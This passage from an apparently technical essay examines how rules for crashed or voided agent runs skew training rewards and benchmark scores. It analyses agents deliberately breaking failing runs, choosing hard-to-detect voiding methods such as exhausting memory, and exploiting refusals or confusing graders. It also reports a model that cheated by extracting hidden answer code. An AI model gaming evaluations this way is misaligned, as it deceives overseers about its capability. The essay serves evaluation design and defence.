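Suppose an auditor resumes 40 voided runs from just before they broke and prevents the agent from breaking them again. Four succeed, compared with 50% of completed runs on the same tasks. If the voided runs had been going as well as the others, about 20 should have succeeded, and the chance of four or fewer successes would be about one in ten million. The runs that broke were going worse than the ones that finished, so discarding them makes the agent look better than it is.

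This doesn't yet show that the agent breaks its bad attempts at a given task. Suppose half of the completed runs were on an easy task with a 90% success rate and half on a hard one with a 10% success rate. The average is 50%. If all 40 voided runs came from the hard task, four successes is the number expected at its 10% success rate. Hard tasks also tend to need more memory and time, so they could easily produce most of the crashes. The auditor has to compare voided and completed runs within each task.

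If the gap remains, it shows selection, meaning that failing attempts break more often than successful ones, but it doesn't show that the agent meant to break them. An agent that is stuck may run more commands, open larger files and repeat the whole test suite to find the problem, all of which make a crash more likely.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose an experiment that could give better evidence of the agent's motive. The auditor restores one state several times and changes only the history the agent sees. For a coding agent, half of the copies could show that the last test passed and the other half that it failed, with identical code and machines. If the agent breaks more runs after the false report of a failed test, its belief that it is failing contributes to the breaks. The auditor would still have to check that the extra breaks didn't come from honest debugging, and even then couldn't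 tell a plan to escape a bad score from a learned reaction to failed tests.

Developers don't need to settle this to choose a rule, because training can strengthen a habit that removes failing runs whatever the agent intends.

### How often a void must be caught

An agent has no incentive to void a run if the developers catch it often enough. Suppose that a discarded run is worth 0.5 to the agent, going on is worth 0.1, and a void that the developers detect costs it 1, for a score of −1. If they detect a share d of voids, voiding is worth 0.5(1 − d) − d. This is less than 0.1 when

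d > 0.4/1.5,

or about 27%. In general, if a discarded run is worth b, going on is worth p and a detected void costs F, the developers need to detect a share greater than (b − p)/(b + F).

The share of voids that developers have to catch depends heavily on the penalty. If a detected void scores 0, they have to catch 80%. If it scores −0.2, as crashed runs did in Pu and colleagues' software-repair training, they have to catch 57%. With a penalty of 1, the required share is 27%, but it rises to 33% for a run with no chance of success, because the agent gains more by voiding it.

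The developers have to reach this share for every method of voiding, not just on average. Suppose an agent can void a run by making a malformed tool call, which the developers always detect, or by exhausting the container's memory, which they detect 10% of the time. If it uses both equally often, they catch 55% of its voids. But exhausting the memory is worth 0.35, well above the 0.1 from continuing, so training can shift the agent towards that method.

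Removing an agent's way of voiding its own episode is safer than trying to detect when the agent uses it. Zarov and colleagues considered refusing to grade a program whenever its sandbox failed to start. They rejected the idea because an agent could disable the sandbox and turn every grade into an error, which would end the session without a score. Their system grades the program anyway and records the sandbox failure alongside the result.

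### Punishing innocent crashes

Deterrence doesn't require accurate detection. If developers penalized a random 27% of all broken runs, voiding would be worth about 0.1, the same as if they caught 27% of the real voids. In effect, every broken run would score 0.1. Better detection helps because fewer of the penalties fall on runs that the agent didn't void.

Even with a fairly good detector, most penalties can fall on innocent runs. Suppose 1,000 runs break, 100 of them because the agent voided them. If the detector catches 60% of the voids and wrongly flags 10% of the other breaks, the developers penalize 60 voids and 90 innocent crashes. If repairing the machines prevented two-thirds of the innocent crashes, the detector would wrongly flag only 30 runs, and two-thirds of the penalties would fall on real voids.

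False accusations can also make training favour a quick method over a careful one, as false failures did in the earlier example with dying servers. Suppose the careful method succeeds in 65% of the runs that finish, and server faults break 10% of its runs. The quick method succeeds in 60%, and server faults break 2%. If discarded runs score 0.5 and there are no false accusations, the careful method averages 0.635 and the quick one 0.598. Each false accusation lowers a run's score by 1.5, from 0.5 to −1. If the detector attributes more than about 31% of the server faults to the agent, training favours the quick method, although it is worse on a reliable machine. With the 27% lottery, the careful method would stay barely ahead.

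A harsher penalty works at a lower detection rate but does more harm when applied by mistake. With a penalty of 9, catching just over 4% of voids would be enough. But suppose a group of eight attempts contains four successes, three failures and one server crash that the developers wrongly penalize. The average score falls to −0.625, so the three failures have positive advantages and the update reinforces them.

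Some developers avoid the problem by looking at when a run broke instead of why. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on repairing computer infrastructure, where damaging the machine is a realistic mistake. It retries a run only if the setup fails before the agent starts. After that, it grades whatever state the agent leaves behind, and gives a zero if the damage prevents the grading program from running, so an agent "cannot earn a retry by breaking its own environment". The agent is also held responsible for any server fault during the run, so this rule suits reliable machines best.

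Generous limits can also leave fewer broken runs whose cause is unclear. Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets its resources by the method from Anthropic's study and gives every task eight hours. Its maintainers report that the strongest models rarely or never time out, and that the remaining errors are mostly refusals and answers that exceed the token limit, both of which come from the model. But generous limits can also make the tasks easier, as Anthropic found when it removed the cap.

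Some crashes remain ambiguous. Pu and colleagues point out that dropping a crash the agent caused makes the results look too good, while scoring a server's crash as a failure makes them look too bad. If server faults break 0.5% of runs, scoring all of them as failures lowers the average by at most half a percentage point. The error from dropping the agent's own crashes has no such limit, because training can make those crashes more common. When server faults are this rare, developers should score a doubtful crash as an ordinary failure and discard only the runs that broke before the agent did anything. If faults are as common as in the early KAT-Coder audit, which found them in 16% of runs, it makes more sense to repair the machines first.

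## How the rule changes a published score

During an evaluation, the rule for broken runs determines which runs count towards the published score and which ones the developers repeat. The model doesn't learn from the rule at this stage, but the rule can still affect later models, since developers use scores to decide which version to keep.

### One set of runs, several scores

Suppose a coding agent makes 100 runs, of which 60 pass, 25 fail and 15 break. If the developers discard the broken runs, the score is 60/85, or 70.6%. If they count the broken runs as failures, it is 60%. If they estimate that 20% of the broken runs would have passed, they add three passes and report 63%.

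Without assuming anything about the broken runs, the developers know only that between 0 and 15 of them would have passed, so the score lies between 60% and 75%. The failure rule gives 60%. The discard rule gives a figure between the two, and using it amounts to assuming that broken runs would have passed as often as finished ones.

The range of possible scores is as wide as the share of runs that broke, and collecting more runs doesn't narrow it. The standard error of a 60% score is about 5 points with 100 runs and 0.5 points with 10,000. If 15% of runs broke, the scores under the discard rule and the failure rule would differ by 10.6 points in both cases.

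Two models can also swap ranks. Suppose the agent above is model A, and model B passes 64 runs, fails 34 and breaks 2.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, failed, broken | 60, 25, 15 | 64, 34, 2 |
| Discard | 70.6% | 65.3% |
| Failure | 60% | 64% |
| Estimate of 20% | 63% | 64.4% |
| Bounds | 60–75% | 64–66% |

Model A leads by 5 points if the developers discard broken runs, and model B leads by 4 if they count them as failures. The true order depends on how the broken runs would have ended. If both of B's would have failed, A is ahead only if at least five of its 15 would have passed. A needs at least seven if both of B's would have passed.

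### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses the 50% time horizon as its main measure. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that a model has an even chance of completing. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. The lowest and highest figures correspond to the bounds in our example, since nobody knows how many of those attempts would have succeeded without cheating.

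The discard figure was also the less certain of the two for which METR could calculate a 95% confidence interval, which ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so METR had little evidence of where the curve falls. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

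Cheating is the model's own behavior, so discarding attempts that involve cheating would create a perverse incentive. A model that was about to fail a long task could raise its measured time horizon by cheating in a way that METR's reviewers would notice.

### Choosing between versions

Suppose a company has two versions of a model, and each would pass 60 of 100 tasks if no run broke. The first finishes every run and scores 60%. The second breaks 15 of the runs it would have failed, so under the discard rule it passes 60 of the remaining 85 and scores 70.6%. If the company releases the second version and trains its next model from it, the habit of breaking runs carries over, although no training update rewarded it.

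The players that crashed Rise of Atlantis also spread by surviving a selection step. Selection pressure is usually much weaker when a company chooses between versions, because it compares a handful of them, while a training run compares many thousands of attempts. But it adds to any effect training has already had, and a company that discards broken runs in both training and evaluation won't see the problem in either score.

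### Which endings a model can have excluded

Most benchmarks, like most training systems, exclude runs whose endings their developers attribute to the machines rather than the model. A model can benefit if it can cause a run to end this way.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, left few such endings. They ran 15 open-weight models on 24 tasks, such as booking a trip or matching invoices, for a total of 1,080 episodes. A fixed rule gives each episode exactly one terminal reason. Zhu and colleagues score the final state if the model

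- submits its work,
- replies without calling a tool,
- writes a tool call that the server can't read,
- repeats itself until a detector stops it, or
- uses up its budget.

They count an episode as an infrastructure failure if it has a server error, a framework error, an unclassified ending, or a timeout that leaves nothing to score. They rerun each such episode once with the same random seed and keep both records.

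Under this scheme, Composer's malformed tool calls would still have been scored. Models would also find it difficult to crash the system, because they have no terminal and act only through the tools for each task. The team tested those tools with 21,760 malformed or extreme calls, and the tools rejected them with ordinary error messages. None of the 1,080 episodes in the final data ended for an infrastructure reason.

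The strict rule lowered the scores of one small Nvidia model, which ended 64 of its 72 episodes with a text reply instead of a tool call. In 60 of these, the text was a tool call written in a format the server didn't recognize. Zhu and colleagues kept the scores but planned to repeat their pooled comparisons without this model.

DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 programming tasks from the company Datacurve, unrelated to Together AI's coding agent of the same name. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, a run that times out or fills the model's context window counts as a failure, while the score excludes provider and infrastructure errors. A model can hardly cause an outage at its provider, but its commands might crash the container it works in. A crash would help the model's score only if the benchmark classes it as an infrastructure error, and Epoch AI doesn't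 specify whether it does.

*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, scores a run that exhausts its memory as the agent's failure, so an agent can't void a bad run that way. *Group of Skills* (2026) excludes runs that can't be graded because the environment crashed, so an agent that caused a crash could keep a bad result out of its score. Both count timeouts as failures.

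*EverydayBench* (2026) does the opposite with timeouts, repeating an interrupted attempt until one finishes cleanly. This would help some agents far more than others. In tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that timeouts accounted for 68% of failed runs with the agent program Claude Code and 18% with Gemini CLI. If an agent of each kind passed half of its runs, excluding timeouts would raise the first agent's score from 50% to 76% and the second's to only 55%. The two programs ran different models, so the difference in timeouts may not be due to the programs alone.

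The remaining errors in Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, are mostly refusals and exceeded output limits. The maintainers don't specify in their announcement how these errors affect the score. They removed two tasks because of refusals, which makes sense if the benchmark is meant to measure skill, since a refusal reveals little about what a model can do. But removing a task discards it for every model, including those that attempted it. If two models each pass 70 of 100 tasks, and the first refuses two tasks that the second passes, removing those two tasks gives the first a score of 71.4% and the second 69.4%.

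The output limit also depends partly on how the maintainers run a model. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes exceeded its limit, and the maintainers note they hadn't enabled a setting that allows 128,000 output tokens. A reader can't tell from the score alone whether such a failure was due to the model or the setting.

SWE-bench grades a run by testing the patch it produces, as Gao and colleagues note in their comparison of benchmarks. The test doesn't show why a run produced no patch. Unless the people running the agent report how each run ended, readers can't tell whether the agent gave up or its server failed, or whether the run was a second attempt.

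Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, leaves much of the choice to developers. By default, it stops an evaluation at the first error. According to UK AISI, a developer can then use a retry command that repeats only the failed attempts, which would give a model that crashed its sandbox another try. Developers can also set Inspect to tolerate errors in a limited share of attempts, such as up to 10%, and it leaves those attempts unscored. When a model refuses, Inspect normally scores whatever the agent had produced, but one setting turns refusals into errors. If that setting is on and errors go unscored, a model could remove a task from its score by declining it.

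A model could also benefit from giving an answer that confuses the grading model, because UK AISI's scoring policy excludes an attempt when the grading model returns an unreadable verdict. Inspect doesn't automatically ask for another verdict.

These settings matter beyond UK AISI's own tests. METR, for example, announced in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that it had moved its evaluations to Inspect. METR makes six runs of each task and restarts runs when its infrastructure breaks. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens, and human reviewers decide whether to rescore runs that its checks flag for cheating.

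### What reruns change

Rerunning broken attempts and dropping them can give quite different scores, even when the agent doesn't break runs on purpose. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, with one run of each. No easy run breaks, and 45 pass. On the hard tasks, 30 runs break, 4 pass and 16 fail. Dropping the broken runs gives 49/70, or 70%, because most of the hard tasks are left out. If each broken task is instead rerun until it finishes, and these tasks pass 20% of the time like the hard tasks that finished the first time, the score is 55%.

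Developers who run each task several times can avoid most of this distortion by averaging within each task first and then across tasks. *Async-RBench* (2026) does this, with three runs of each of its 200 tasks in each of two settings. The method still needs at least one scored run of each task, and it can't correct for attempts that break because they are going badly.

A rerun also gives the agent another chance to succeed, which raises the score as in the earlier example of free reruns. UK AISI warns that retries can shift the results if some kinds of task trigger errors more often, because those tasks get more attempts. It advises developers to check afterwards whether retried attempts scored differently from the others. As with resumed runs, the comparison should be between attempts at the same task.

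Reusing the same seed can reduce the advantage of a second attempt, but it repeats the original attempt only if the machine and its software also match closely. During the *AGIBenchmark* tests, a handover between rented machines caused 11 episodes to run twice. The three pairs that ran on the same machine matched token for token. The eight pairs that ran with different versions of the graphics driver all diverged, and in five of them the score changed or only one copy received a correction that the test was supposed to deliver.

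For these 11 episodes, Zhu and colleagues kept the copy assigned by a table made before the runs. Keeping the better copy would have raised a 50% success rate to 75%, if the two copies were independent. *Async-RBench* forbids choosing the best of several valid attempts or rerunning an episode because of a low score.

### A vocabulary from clinical trials

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when, for example, a patient in a trial of a blood-pressure drug stops taking it, needs a second medicine or dies before the final measurement. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug regulators, covers such cases in its E9(R1) guideline (ICH, 2020). In its training material, ICH calls them "intercurrent events", meaning events after treatment begins that affect how to interpret a measurement or whether it exists.

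The training material treats data missing because a patient left the study as a separate problem. The same distinction is useful for agents. Running out of memory happens during the task, and developers have to decide whether avoiding it is part of the job. If a finished run's log disappears, the run had a result, but the developers don't know it.

*Why estimands are needed to define treatment effects in clinical trials* lists five strategies for intercurrent events. Two of them correspond closely to rules for broken runs:

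- **Composite:** The event becomes part of the outcome. A trial might count a patient as a success only if their blood pressure falls without a second medicine. For an agent, success would mean solving the task without breaking the run, which is the failure rule.
- **Hypothetical:** The outcome is the value that would have occurred without the event. For an agent, this is the estimate rule.

For our 100 runs, 60% and 63% can both be correct because the two strategies measure different things. The composite score measures how often the agent delivers a working fix on machines like those in the test. The hypothetical score estimates how often it would do so on better machines, provided that the 20% estimate is right. A developer could reasonably use a composite strategy for a time limit that users will also impose, and a hypothetical one for a provider outage during the test.

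*SWE-Master* tests whatever work existed when the run broke. This resembles a third strategy, "while on treatment", which uses a patient's measurements up to the event.

The discard rule has no exact counterpart on the list. The nearest is the "principal stratum" strategy, which looks only at patients who would not experience the event. To compare two models this way, developers would need to limit the comparison to tasks on which neither model would break its run. Under the discard rule, they instead score each model on the runs it happened to finish, which in our example are 85 for model A and 98 for model B. A's missing runs may be on the hardest tasks. *Async-RBench* comes closer to the principal stratum strategy when it compares its two settings, since it uses only pairs of runs with a valid score in both.

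### What a report should disclose

Readers can calculate most of these scores if a report gives the counts. For each model, it should list the number of planned runs and how many passed, failed, timed out, hit a token limit, ran out of memory, refused, lost a server or provider, or went ungraded. A reader who disagrees with how the developers classified timeouts can then move them to another category. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends storing why each run ended, which makes these counts easy to produce.

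The counts should include attempts that don't appear in the final score. *Accelerate Bench* publishes these counts for eight agents. Besides 768 scored runs, it lists 215 that ended after repeated failures of the connection to the model, 108 that the infrastructure cancelled and 18 that stopped with a runtime error. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) counts reruns and exclusions separately for each agent configuration. A total for all models could hide that one of them caused most of the broken runs.

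Developers should also count attempts before averaging them. If an agent attempts a task twice in Inspect, and one attempt passes while the other goes unscored, the task's default average is 1. The summary then shows one scored task and none unscored, so the broken attempt is visible only in the detailed log.

Even one missing decision can distort a score. In the first round of *MANGO Arena*, 22 of one model's 288 calls failed. Each failure produced an order of zero, which also counted as a rule violation. The paper recommends separately reporting how often an agent made no decision.

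The rerun rule should be written down before the first run and should specify which endings qualify, how many reruns are allowed and which result counts. In two *AGIBenchmark* episodes, for example, a computer paused for at least 40 minutes, once because someone had closed a laptop's lid. Both episodes later ended for reasons that the rules attributed to the model, so Zhu and colleagues kept them. Without a rule, they would have had to decide whether to keep the episodes when they could already see the scores.

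A report should give the score under all three rules, explain how the developers obtained the estimate and include the bounds. If a model leads under the failure rule by more than its rival's share of broken runs, no assumption about those runs can reverse the order. Model B leads model A by 4 points, but 15% of A's runs broke, so their order remains uncertain. In a set of additional experiments in *From Evidence to Action* (2026), only 11 of 2,073 planned runs went unscored. If each model lost runs at that rate, a lead of 0.6 points under the failure rule would settle the order on those runs, though chance could still change it if the test were repeated.
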